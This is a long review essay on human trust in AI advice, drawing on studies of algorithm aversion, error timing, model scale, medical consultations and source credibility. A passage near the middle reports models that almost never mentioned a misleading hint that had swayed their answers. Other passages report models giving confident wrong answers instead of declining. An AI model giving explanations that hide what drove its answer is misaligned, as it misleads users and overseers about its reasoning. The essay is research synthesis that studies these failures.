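Trust also depends on the alternative to the algorithm. Most participants in the 2015 studies had to give up their own forecasts to use the algorithm's, while Logg and colleagues mostly compared an algorithm with other people. In one of their later experiments, the preference for algorithms weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. In another, professionals who regularly made forecasts relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, which made them less accurate. An experienced extension officer might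 discount a good app in the same way, though nobody tested extension officers.

Algorithm aversion is harder to reconcile with the speed-dating experiment, in which people followed the model more after learning that it was wrong one time in five. The form of the feedback is a likely reason. Dietvorst and colleagues showed people forecasts one at a time, and a model that misses by more than 20 points on average looks wrong nearly every time. Yin and colleagues showed only the model's total of correct predictions, next to the participant's own lower total. Their participants could also accept or reject each prediction, while participants in the business-school experiment had to hand over all ten decisions or none. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people are readier to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Neither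 team varied the form of the feedback on its own, so its effect here is only a plausible explanation.

Everett and colleagues report that trust falls especially quickly when an algorithm fails at a task people consider easy. A farmer who sees an app mistake a bean plant for maize may stop trusting its pesticide doses, even if those come from a reliable table.

### When the error comes, and how serious it is

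Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, tested whether the severity and timing of an AI's error affect how much it reduces trust. Their 364 online participants imagined being either a military operator looking for security threats or a moderator protecting children on social media. Each saw 14 images with an AI label, said whether they agreed, and then learned the correct label. For most participants, the AI made one mistake, flagging something harmless, while the rest saw no mistakes. The mistake came first, last or at a random point, and 117 other people had judged beforehand whether it was severe or minor. Everyone then rated their trust from 1 to 5.

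| When the error came | Severe error | Minor error |
|---|---|---|
| First image | 2.98 | 3.24 |
| Random position | 3.05 | 3.27 |
| Last image | 2.72 | 3.30 |
| No error | 3.40 | 3.26 |

The two groups in the bottom row saw no errors, so the 0.14 gap between them roughly shows how much the averages vary by chance. By that standard, a minor error made no visible difference, wherever it appeared. A severe error on the last image left trust 0.68 points lower than in the matching group that saw no error, even though the AI had got the other 13 images right.

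Freel and colleagues conclude that late, severe errors damage trust most when the stakes are high, because only the military scenario produced significant differences between individual groups. The evidence for this effect of stakes is weak, because the researchers found no sign that the pattern differed between the two scenarios (p = 0.58) and each of the 16 groups had only about 23 people. The evidence that severity and timing matter is stronger. Both effects remained when the researchers left out the groups that saw no errors, though the extra damage from an error that was both late and severe was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.08).

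Participants rated their trust just after the last image, when late errors were freshest in their minds, so the study can't show whether the effect would have faded. It also covered only false alarms, but a child welfare tool can miss a child in danger, and people may react quite differently to that.

One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." That response is reasonable, because an accuracy figure counts every error equally, while someone deciding whether to depend on a system should care about how bad its worst errors are. The timing of an error is a poorer reason to lose trust. An error on the last image is no better evidence of how often the system fails than an error on the first, unless the system has changed in between, as a chat app may when its owner updates the model. Freel and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this timing effect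 by arranging for a session to end on the system's strongest answers.

### Recovering trust after an error

*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) measured how people's trust in a robot changed after a success and then a scripted failure. Average trust rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after the robot made a delivery, and fell to 57.0 after it failed. An apology made people feel better about the interaction but only partly restored their belief that the robot was reliable. After one failure, 90% were willing to let it try again, but only 63% were willing after two. That drop is roughly appropriate, since a second failure is evidence that the first was not a fluke.

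*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) reviews earlier research on repairing trust and finds that explanations, apologies and promises to improve have worked best, with specific explanations doing better than general admissions of failure. Who corrects the mistake can also matter. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a chatbot gave wrong information, and either the chatbot or another source, such as a web page or an expert chatbot, corrected it. Only self-correction fixed the error without damaging the chatbot's credibility. Participants took the admission as a sign of honesty and attributed the mistake to incomplete information, though some still trusted the chatbot less than before the error.

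People's reactions also depend on the kind of error. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) categorized responses to chatbot mistakes and found that about 18% of responses to hallucinations (information the chatbot had invented) expressed a loss of trust, compared with 9% for ordinary factual errors. Of the responses to biased answers, 40% treated the error as minor. This is a problem if the people judging the system are not the people it is biased against, because a caseworker might dismiss an error that a family would consider disqualifying.

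Recovered trust is useful only if the system deserves it. Suppose the farmer's app recommends a pesticide that Kenya has banned. If the app apologises and she trusts it again, but its product list is still out of date, the apology has made her more vulnerable to the next mistake. A correction at least gives her a legal product. An explanation that the list is two years old is better still, because she would know which other answers to doubt. Studies that measure only whether trust returns can't distinguish these cases.

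### When people never learn whether the advice was right

Most of the experiments on accuracy gave people prompt and reliable feedback, which local decisions often lack. The business-school participants saw immediately how each student had turned out, although the score included job success two years after graduation. A farmer who sprays for armyworm may wait months for her harvest. If it is poor, the app may have misidentified the pest, the dealer may have sold her a diluted product, or the rains may have failed. If it is good, the larvae might have done little damage even without spraying.

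In child welfare, some mistakes are never discovered. In a hypothetical example, an agency runs a scoring tool on 200 reports about children. The tool marks 50 for investigation and 150 for no further action, and the caseworkers follow it. Investigators find serious danger in 30 of the 50 homes and correctly find none in the other 20. Among the 150 children whom nobody visits, ten are in danger. Two come to the agency's attention again within the year, and nobody finds out about the other eight.

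The caseworkers now know about 22 mistakes, and 20 of them are false alarms. They could reasonably conclude that the tool is overcautious and that it caught 30 of the 32 children in danger. In fact, 40 children were in danger, and the tool missed a quarter of them. More experience won't correct this impression, because the same kind of mistake will stay hidden in every new batch of reports. If one of the two known misses ends in a child's death, the caseworkers may suddenly lose trust in the tool, but they still wouldn't know how many children it misses.

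When people can't see outcomes, they rely on cues. Everett and colleagues describe psychological research in which people judge competence and character from very little information and are misled by irrelevant features such as attractiveness. For an AI system, the cues might include fluent writing, a confident tone, a published accuracy figure or the size of the model. Inspecting the outputs may not help much. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) describes earlier research in which non-experts often accepted a system's wrong labels as valid, and so overestimated its accuracy.

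An algorithm's error can reduce people's trust only if they recognise it, which limits how far the laboratory results apply. Where outcomes are late or hidden, the high expectations that Logg and colleagues found may persist, and over-reliance may be a bigger danger than algorithm aversion. This is an inference from how the experiments worked, since none followed farmers or caseworkers over a season or a year.

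### Preferring a system that reasons as its user would

People who can't check a system's results can still compare its reasoning with their own. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 150 people in the United States how much it matters to them that a system reasons as they do. In one part of the survey, respondents imagined being a hospital administrator who, when short of staff, uses AI to decide which patient receives a kidney. They ranked six systems that differed in whether they reasoned as the respondent would, whether their explanations were easy to understand, and whether the respondent could modify the system.

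The survey told respondents to assume that all six systems were equally accurate. It defined accuracy, unusually, as matching the decisions the respondent would make with enough time and information. The question therefore tested whether people still cared about a system's reasoning when every system was equally likely to give them the decisions they would make themselves. It did not address which system would save more patients.

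Survey respondents most preferred a system that reasoned as they would, was easy to understand and could be modified. They ranked a similar system that they could not modify second, ahead of one that was easy to understand and modifiable but reasoned in an unfamiliar way, so they put familiar reasoning ahead of the ability to make changes. In a separate question about 16 uses of AI, a clear majority preferred human-like reasoning in only five, including medical allocation and bail. For predicting the weather, many had no preference or favoured a system that could not provide explanations.

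The wording of the question about the 16 uses may have helped the most popular system. Keswani and colleagues described its reasoning as like that of "a thoughtful, informed person" and another system's as possibly "unfamiliar or foreign". Few people would pick the second description if picking the first had no drawback.

The survey also asked how much five qualities would increase people's trust when the stakes were low and when lives were at risk. On a scale from 0 to 5, the importance of a clear explanation rose by 0.80 points with higher stakes, and that of accuracy by 0.65. The importance of making the same decisions as the respondent rose by 0.37, the smallest increase of the five.

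The survey held accuracy equal, so it can't show how much accuracy people would give up for familiar reasoning. A real administrator would rarely know that two systems were equally accurate, and might take familiar reasoning as evidence that a system was better. Respondents also didn't use any of the systems, so their rankings don't show which system's advice they would follow or which system's mistakes they would catch. And they weren't the patients waiting for a kidney, who might care more about survival rates than about whether the software reasons like the administrator.

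A system that reasons like its user may also make the same mistakes. If an extension officer and an app both mistake nutrient deficiency for pest damage, for the same reasons, their agreement will reassure the officer when a second opinion would have been most useful. More than half of the respondents to the kidney question said it was essential or very desirable for a system to correct systematic errors and biases that they would be prone to themselves. To do that, a system would sometimes have to reason differently from its user.

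## Do larger and more capable models earn more trust?

Larger language models usually answer more questions correctly, and people tend to trust a system more after seeing it do well. But a model's size, its accuracy, how much people trust it and how much trust it deserves can change independently, so an organisation that switches to a larger model may not gain more trust or deserve it.

Model scale is a model's size in parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), training data and computation. Benchmark accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right on a standard test. Two models can have the same benchmark accuracy even if one fails only on questions that anyone would recognise as hard and the other also fails on some easy ones. Users can react only to what they notice, usually the wording of an answer and sometimes its result.

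Users rarely have a chance to notice a model's size. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) describes an Icelandic public service that answers questions about the European Union. It uses Google's Gemini Pro for most questions and a lighter model, Gemini Flash, as a fallback, but citizens see the service's name whichever model answers. Surveys seldom distinguish between models either. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports a survey of 2,002 adults in which between 63% and 70% at least somewhat trusted the accuracy of chatbot information on public services, elections, climate change, health and legal matters. The questions were about "AI chatbots" in general, so the results can't show whether people with better models trust them more.

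### When models stop declining to answer

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared 32 models released between 2020 and 2023 from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open-science BLOOM families. The smallest had 350 million parameters and the largest of known size had about 176 billion. The tasks included adding numbers, unscrambling words, naming cities, answering science questions and reworking information, such as putting a patient's drugs in alphabetical order.

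The researchers sorted responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant responses included refusals, excuses and text that didn't answer the question. Larger models and models with more training in following instructions gave more correct answers. They also avoided fewer questions, but plausible wrong answers replaced many of the avoidant responses.

Suppose a small model answers 40 of 100 farming questions correctly, gives no usable answer to 45 and gets 15 wrong. A larger model gets 70 right, gives no usable answer to 2 and gets 28 wrong. The larger model scores far higher on a benchmark that counts correct answers. But when the small model fails, the farmer usually knows and can ask someone else, whereas nearly all of the larger model's failures look like advice. The larger model gives 30 more good answers and 13 more bad ones, so it is worse overall if a bad answer does over 2.3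 times as much harm as a good one does good.

Model size only partly explained the rise in wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues compared LLaMA and BLOOM models with versions given extra training to follow instructions. The versions with extra training avoided far fewer questions and gave more wrong answers. Among models without this training, larger ones also gave more wrong answers than smaller ones. Developers had usually penalised answers that hedged or sounded uncertain, which suggests that they could have trained for a different balance between avoiding questions and answering them wrongly.

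More capable models also still made errors on easy questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with little gain on the easy ones. Zhou and colleagues describe models that could add numbers of 50 digits or more and still fail at "Add 3913 and 92". A person who has seen a model get the long sum right has little reason to check the short one. People asked to judge the models' outputs often marked wrong answers as correct, sometimes even when they recognised the question as hard. The main exceptions were easy additions and many of the anagrams, where checking takes little effort.

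These models are now several generations old, and the study left out models that use tools or extended reasoning. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of examples of similar failures in newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because the examples were hand-picked, they show that the failures still occurred in late 2024 but not how often.

*AbstentionBench* (2025) tests more systematically whether models abstain when a question has no good answer, for instance because it omits a necessary fact or rests on a false assumption. Larger models were no better at abstaining. Extra training in reasoning made models more accurate but worse at abstaining. More accurate models abstained better on maths problems with missing information, but worse on questions about events after their training data ended.

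The fault seems at least partly fixable. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models often answered unanswerable questions even though they could detect the problem, and that a two-stage method made them abstain more without harming their reasoning. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that changing what training rewards also improved abstention. In *AbstentionBench*, carefully written standing instructions helped too. In the Icelandic service, when the model had to answer from a fixed archive that didn't cover a question, it declined instead of inventing an answer. Einarsson and colleagues judge that the newest systems have narrowed some of the gaps Zhou's team found.

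An organisation choosing a model for pesticide advice would learn more by testing it on questions it should decline than by looking at its parameter count.

### How people decide where to use a model

Even a model that beats another on every kind of question can do worse in practice, because people choose which questions to give it (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024, *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*).

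A benchmark fixes the questions in advance. If one model gets right everything that another does, and more besides, it can't score lower on any fixed set. Outside the laboratory, people try a few questions, see how the model does and form beliefs about what else it can do. Then they use it wherever they expect it to succeed. The share of good answers they get is therefore

performance = Σ h(x | f) × t(x, f(x))

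where h(x | f) is the share of uses that go to question x when people have model f, and t is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A better model raises t for some questions. It can also change h, by encouraging people to bring questions it can't answer.

Suppose farmers in one district have 100 questions, of which 40 are about identifying pests, 30 about pesticide doses for maize and 30 about doses for beans. A basic app identifies every pest correctly and gets every dose wrong. Its doses are so obviously wrong that farmers soon use it only for pests, and they get 40 good answers and no bad ones. A more capable app also gets the maize doses right but still gets the bean doses wrong. Farmers check a few of its maize doses, find them correct and conclude that the app is good at doses. They bring it all 100 questions and get 70 good answers and 30 bad ones.

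If a good answer saves $10 and a bad one costs $30, the basic app leaves the farmers $400 better off and the capable one leaves them $200 worse off. If a bad answer cost only $5, the capable app would leave them $550 better off, compared with $400 for the basic one. If the farmers had known to stop at beans, the capable app would have saved them $700. The loss came from their sensible but false inference, not from the extra ability itself.

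To study how people make such inferences, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 responses in an online survey, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks. Respondents estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they kept their original estimate. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, on the responses, and it could partly predict the revisions people did make. Its predictions suggested that people were more likely to change their minds after seeing a wrong answer than a right one.

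They then compared the predicted beliefs with the actual performance of eight models, using 500 sampled pairs of questions. The score runs from 0 to 1. It is higher when people expect success on questions the model gets right and failure on those it gets wrong. The second part counts for more when people need to be surer before they use the model. At a threshold of 50% the two parts have equal weight, while at 99% an unexpected error counts 99 times as much as an unexpected success. The results for three of the models were:

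| Confidence needed before using the model | Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | Llama-2 (70 billion) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at the 50% level and worst at the 99% level. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the largest models can give people false confidence when the stakes are high.

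The table shows a very small reversal. GPT-4 was still ahead at 90%, and at 99% it trailed Alpaca by only 0.013. At the 99% threshold, the score mostly reflects how much people doubted a model on the questions it got wrong. A score near 0.38 means they still gave the model a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly, and this was true of the weak models too. People could hardly foresee any model's errors from one earlier answer, and their expectations of GPT-4 were only slightly worse.

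The test also used predicted beliefs, and nobody chose where to use a model. It allowed only one earlier answer, whereas an extension officer who has used an app for a season has seen many more. The argument that a better model can do worse is logically sound, but the test is weak evidence of how often this happens.

### When the model's knowledge doesn't reach the user

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when ordinary people consult a knowledgeable model. The Oxford-led team gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom up to two of ten written scenarios each. In each scenario, the participant had symptoms at home and had to choose a course of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Participants also named the medical conditions they thought relevant.

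Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they agreed on the best course of action, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models, without telling them which, or to a control group whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

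The team also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, then checked how often each model mentioned a relevant condition when talking to participants.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when working alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the best action when working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

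Participants who used the models did much worse than the models alone, naming a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and choosing the best action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose actions about as well, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

Communication between people and the models failed in both directions. On average, the models named a relevant condition about 26 percentage points less often when talking to a person than when working alone, which suggests that people hadn't told them enough. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message left out important information, and only seven of those 16 participants supplied more later. Doctors avoid this problem by asking questions, because patients may not know which symptoms matter.

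About another 34 points were lost between the conversation and the participant's final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct, barely better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

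The models themselves made some of the errors. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, the model gave someone in Britain the Australian emergency number.

Tests without people did not predict these results. On medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions, the models sometimes scored above 80% where participants using them scored below 20%. Conversations with simulated patients went better than those with real ones, and the difficult scenarios often differed between the two groups.

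Nobody in the study was ill, and fear might change how carefully people describe their symptoms. The scoring may also exaggerate the gap in naming conditions. An answer counted as correct if any one condition matched the doctors' list, so a model working alone could improve its chances by listing several. But the scoring doesn't explain why the control group did better.

### What has happened with newer models

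Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and the three models they tested are now well behind the best. They expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but thought it unclear whether real users would benefit. No one appears to have repeated the experiment with stronger models, though several newer studies test parts of the problem.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most tests begin with a question that somebody has already put into a useful form, which is work doctors do by taking a patient's history. The paper cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and history matched the final one in 66 cases. If consultations with a model fail at this stage, more medical knowledge won't fix them unless the model also asks the right questions.

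Structure in the conversation seems to help. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) reports a trial that Google's health app offered to 5,960 US adults. The trial compared a chatbot with minimal instructions to two versions of an assistant that led people through preparing for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the structured conversations as more comprehensive, better matched to the patient's health, and about equally safe. Users of the structured assistants more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. The trial didn't test whether people could work out what was wrong with them, so it doesn't overturn the Oxford result.

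Newer products can also give poor advice in tests that involve no real users. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, and *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined how urgently it recommended seeking care. According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), which summarises the results, it recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too urgent in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. In borderline cases, its advice also shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when the description included friends or relatives playing down the symptoms, as real patients' descriptions often do.

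Professional training doesn't remove the problem either. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews randomised trials with physicians. In an early trial, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a 2026 trial, physicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, but not reliably better than the AI alone. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians made 736 decisions about skin conditions. They were more accurate with the model's help, but its wrong answers also misled them.

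### Fewer errors, and errors that are harder to notice

There is still a strong case for capability, because a better model should make fewer of the severe or obvious mistakes that damage trust most. Einarsson and colleagues note that invented facts and references have become less common as models have matured. If people trust a newer model more because it has stopped inventing references, their trust is better founded than before.

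But when errors are rarer, people get less practice at finding them. If a model is wrong once in five answers, nearly everyone who asks it 20 questions will get at least one bad answer. If it is wrong once in 50, about two-thirds of them will get none. Those users are right to trust it more than the first model, but they have learned nothing about where it fails.

Some evidence suggests that laypeople can't see differences in quality between strong models. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 to 30 medical questions from an online forum. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated the answers without knowing which model had written them. The physicians clearly preferred ChatGPT's answers for accuracy and completeness, but the laypeople rated all three models about equally well, including for trustworthiness.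 The ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more accurate tended to be the ones laypeople found harder to understand. With so few raters, this is only suggestive, but it fits the Oxford finding that people struggle to pick out good medical suggestions.

In another part of the same study, the models answered between 86% and 92% of 100 medical exam questions correctly. Adding a hint that pointed to a wrong option lowered accuracy by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. A clinician who includes a mistaken hunch in the question could therefore get back a fluent argument for it and take that as independent support.

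The clearest evidence for both sides comes from *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), which measured how people's beliefs in answers changed after they read an AI's analysis. GPT-5.1 had a helpful effect in 25.6% of cases and a harmful one in 2.4%, compared with 20.0% and 1.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which the paper treats as the weaker model. In 1,000 cases, the stronger model would help 56 more times and do harm 12 more times. It is the better choice unless a harmful change is more than about 4.7 times as bad as a helpful one is good, which might be true when deciding whether to remove a child from a family but surely isn't for a quiz question.

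### The case for small models run locally

A small model needs less computation for each answer, so a clinic or agency may be able to run one on its own computers, and a farmer may be able to run one on a phone. Small models are attractive partly because they cost less and can work offline. *HandsOnAid* (2026) presents an offline first-aid assistant for emergencies in which an internet connection may not be available. Privacy may matter more to a caseworker, since a family's file need not leave the agency's computers.

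Control over updates could also make trust easier to calibrate. When a company updates a model on its own servers, staff who had learned where the old version failed may have to learn where the new one does. An agency that runs its own copy can keep the same version, test it on local cases and tell staff before replacing it, but it also has to keep the model up to date itself.

Running a model locally is different from fitting it to local conditions. A model on a phone in Kenya may contain no information about Kenyan pesticide rules, while one in a distant data centre can answer from the ministry's current list. The phrase "small AI" makes the two easier to confuse. The World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026) uses it for affordable tools that solve specific local problems on basic smartphones, even with limited internet access. One example is MahaVISTAAR, a chatbot that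 answers farmers in Maharashtra in their own languages and shows where its information came from. The article gives no model sizes, so these tools may rely on large models. It reports more than 3 million downloads as proof of farmers' eagerness, but downloads don't measure trust or whether the advice was right.

A narrow tool does have one advantage, which follows from the argument about beans and maize. Farmers can easily learn where to use an app that identifies maize pests and declines everything else. But a large model can have the same restriction, so this is a reason to limit what the app does rather than to make the model smaller. Small models' lead at the 99% threshold is too slight to justify choosing a model because it is small, and a weaker model will usually make more mistakes on the questions it does answer.

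No published study appears to have varied only model size while measuring how much people trust the model. Bean and colleagues came fairly close. They hid which of three models participants were using and afterwards asked them how much they trusted language models. But the three models came from different companies and differed in training, one of them searched the web, and the questions were about language models in general, not the one each participant had used. The comparison of GPT-5.1 with Claude Haiku 4.5 also involved models that differ in more than size, and it measured belief in answers rather than trust in the model.

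A direct test would have people use small and large versions of one model through the same interface, on questions with known answers, and record how much they trusted the model and which advice they followed. Some participants would also need to see a label giving the model's size, true for half of them and false for the rest, to separate the effect of better answers from the effect of believing that bigger models are better.

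## Does it matter who stands behind the advice?

Nearly everyone who opens an app sees whose name is on it, though few know how large the model is. Source credibility is people's judgement of how expert and well-meaning the person or institution behind a message is. The psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale began studying it experimentally in the mid-twentieth century. Researchers still measure both parts of that judgement, often calling them competence and benevolence. Both matter most when people can't check the advice and have to judge the adviser instead.

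When the app recommends a spray, the farmer could attribute the advice to the language model, the company that trained it, the ministry whose logo appears on the opening screen, or an extension officer who recommended the app. These sources may deserve different amounts of trust. The company may be highly skilled but know little about Kenya, and the officer may mean well but never have checked any of the app's answers.

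### The same advice under different names

Researchers can isolate the effect of a name by attributing the same advice to different sources. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) showed 1,502 American adults three conversations in which a fictional person asked whether to eat eggs while trying to lower cholesterol, whether to go to the emergency room with chest discomfort, or whether to freeze their eggs to have children later. The researchers randomly attributed the advice to a licensed nurse called Nurse Dobson, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT.

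For the first two questions, participants gave the human nurse's advice an average credibility of 3.53 on a scale from 1 to 5. ChatGPT's advice scored 3.21 and the AI nurse's 3.13, and the difference between those two could be due to chance. Presenting the AI as a health specialist therefore did not make its advice more credible overall. All three sources scored above the midpoint for competence and benevolence.

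The content of the advice mattered about as much as its source. Some participants saw advice that most people would expect, such as going to the emergency room immediately. Others saw accurate but surprising advice, such as treating acid reflux because the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. On average, participants rated the credibility of the expected advice at 3.46 and the surprising advice at 3.12. The gap was 0.20 points for the question about diet and 0.48 for the one about chest discomfort.

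Some caution about the surprising advice is reasonable, since staying at home with a heart attack could be fatal. But surprising advice lost about as much credibility when it carried the nurse's name as when it came from AI. If the same holds in farming, an extension officer's standing could make a farmer trust all of the app's advice more, but the farmer would still believe "spray now" more readily than "don't spray".

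Landrum and colleagues also measured scepticism about medicine, using statements such as "home remedies are often better than those prescribed by a doctor". More sceptical participants rated the AI nurse as more competent, but the correlation was only 0.18, which accounts for about 3% of the variation. They also rated the human nurse as slightly less benevolent. Each participant judged only one source, so the results don't show that sceptics would choose the AI nurse over the human one.

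ChatGPT gained no such advantage among sceptics. Landrum and colleagues suggest that the AI nurse appealed to sceptics because it seemed to have medical knowledge without belonging to the medical establishment. If so, a hospital that put its name on the system might put off the sceptics it hoped to reach.

### Adding a doctor to the label

Organisations often try to reassure people by having a professional review what an AI system writes. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) tested whether this works. Across two studies, 2,280 participants read four short exchanges about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. The label attributed the answers to a doctor, an AI chatbot, or both together.

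In the first study, people rated the doctor's advice as more reliable than the chatbot's by 0.28 standard deviations, a fairly small difference, and more reliable than the joint advice by 0.29. Adding a doctor to the AI label therefore did not raise the rating. The pattern was the same in the second study, which used a representative British sample. People were also less willing to follow the advice whenever the label mentioned AI. ChatGPT had drafted every answer and a doctor had checked and edited it, so the joint label was the only accurate one.

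The bias did not appear in every measure. The labels did not affect how easy people found the answers to understand. At the end of the second study, participants could save a link to the (fictitious) service that had supposedly produced the advice. About 19% did so in both the doctor and the AI groups, and 23% in the joint group, but the differences were not significant. However, saving a link takes almost no effort and shows curiosity more than a willingness to depend on the service.

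One possible reason the doctor didn't help is that people discount a human's contribution once they suspect AI was involved. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes an experiment in which the more readers believed AI had edited a reply labelled as human, the less empathetic they found it. But according to *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (2026), some experiments on doctors who use AI found that people accepted joint decisions about as readily as a doctor's alone, while others found a loss of trust.

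### Why a local officer might succeed where the label failed

Field reports from farming projects suggest that people trust AI advice more when a named local officer approves it, as when extension officers in Ghana verified a system's answers. Several differences between these projects and the experiments could explain why their results conflict.

Participants saw the doctor mentioned only in the text of the joint label, so they couldn't ask that doctor a question or complain if the advice went wrong. A farmer may have known her extension officer for years, and the officer has a local reputation to lose. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* argues that a responsible professional must remain identifiable when advice requires clinical judgement. If the farmer can find the person responsible for the advice, she has a practical reason to trust it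 that an anonymous reviewer doesn't give her.

The label also left the doctor's role vague. The second study described the joint source as a chatbot "revised and supplemented by a licensed medical doctor", which doesn't show how much the doctor changed or who had the final say. Reis and colleagues cite other research in which people trusted a combination of human and AI more after being assured that humans would make the final decision. An officer who says "I checked this, and I would use the second product" makes the division of work much clearer.

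Another explanation is that the field reports overstate the effect. If farmers trust an app more after an officer starts approving its advice, the cause could be a good harvest or growing familiarity with the app. Farmers might also say they trust it out of politeness when the officer, or someone working with the officer, asks them. A fair comparison would need some farmers to receive the same advice without the officer's approval and others to receive it from the officer with no mention of AI. Reis and colleagues included both comparisons, so their result is more reliable, but they tested an anonymous doctor, who differs from a local officer.

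A real review can also improve the advice. The label experiments used the same text under each label, so they excluded the main benefit of having an expert read it. If an officer removes a banned pesticide from an answer, the farmer is right to trust the corrected version more.

The value of the officer's name depends on how much the officer checks. Suppose an app gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and the officer's name appears on all of them. If the officer reads every answer and corrects three-quarters of the mistakes, 5 wrong answers remain. If an equally careful officer has time to read only one answer in ten, 18 or 19 remain. Farmers see the same name in both cases, and the second is plausible because Kenya has so few public officers.

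### Trust in the people around a system

When people who build AI systems or are affected by them discuss trust, they often talk about other people. In *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making*, Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) interviewed seven AI practitioners and seven people, mostly job applicants, who had been subject to AI-assisted decisions. They concluded that other people influence trust in a system more than its features do.

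Some practitioners said that clients who trusted the development team trusted the system before it existed. One practitioner said that good reports from other users raised trust and that confirmation from an expert in the field raised it further. One affected person linked trust in a system to trust in the organisation using it, and said the organisation should at least disclose that it uses the system. Five of the seven affected people said that a certificate's value depended on who issued it.

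One affected person distrusted any mix of human and machine decisions because nobody had defined who did what. That objection is consistent with the experiments by Reis and colleagues, in which the joint label did poorly.

The interviews are better evidence of what people notice than of what influences them. The researchers interviewed only 14 people, including friends, colleagues and people they suggested. People can also be unaware of what sways them. Few participants in the nurse experiment would probably have said they trusted advice because it was what they expected to hear. The affected people had another reason to talk about other people, since most had never used the systems and had little else to judge.

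Trusting the people behind a system can also mislead. One interviewee said that Elon Musk's admirers, for example, trust his products "even if it does not benefit them in the end". His popularity is a poor guide to whether a particular product works.

Distrust of other people may also lead some to turn to AI. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, gave 55 Colombian undergraduates 30 situations and asked whom they would turn to in each: an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest. Students chose an adult 35% of the time and a chatbot 28%. They favoured chatbots for factual questions and people for social and moral ones. Students who had reported less trust in people were more likely to choose AI, a pattern the researchers call "deferred trust".

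The title overstates what the study can show. Its 55 participants came from psychology and nursing courses at one university, and the study did not experimentally vary their trust in people. The design also accounts for part of the result, because a student who distrusts peers, adults and priests has only two options left, both of them machines. Choosing one may reflect a lack of alternatives more than confidence in AI. Still, together with the results for medical sceptics, the study is a reason not to assume that everyone finds a human name reassuring.

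In the British survey by Enock and Margetts, most people trusted human experts more than chatbots. On health, legal matters, elections and public services, respondents trusted chatbots less than they trusted experts, online search, or friends and family. They trusted chatbots more than newspapers and television, and much more than social media. On climate change, they also trusted chatbots over friends and family.

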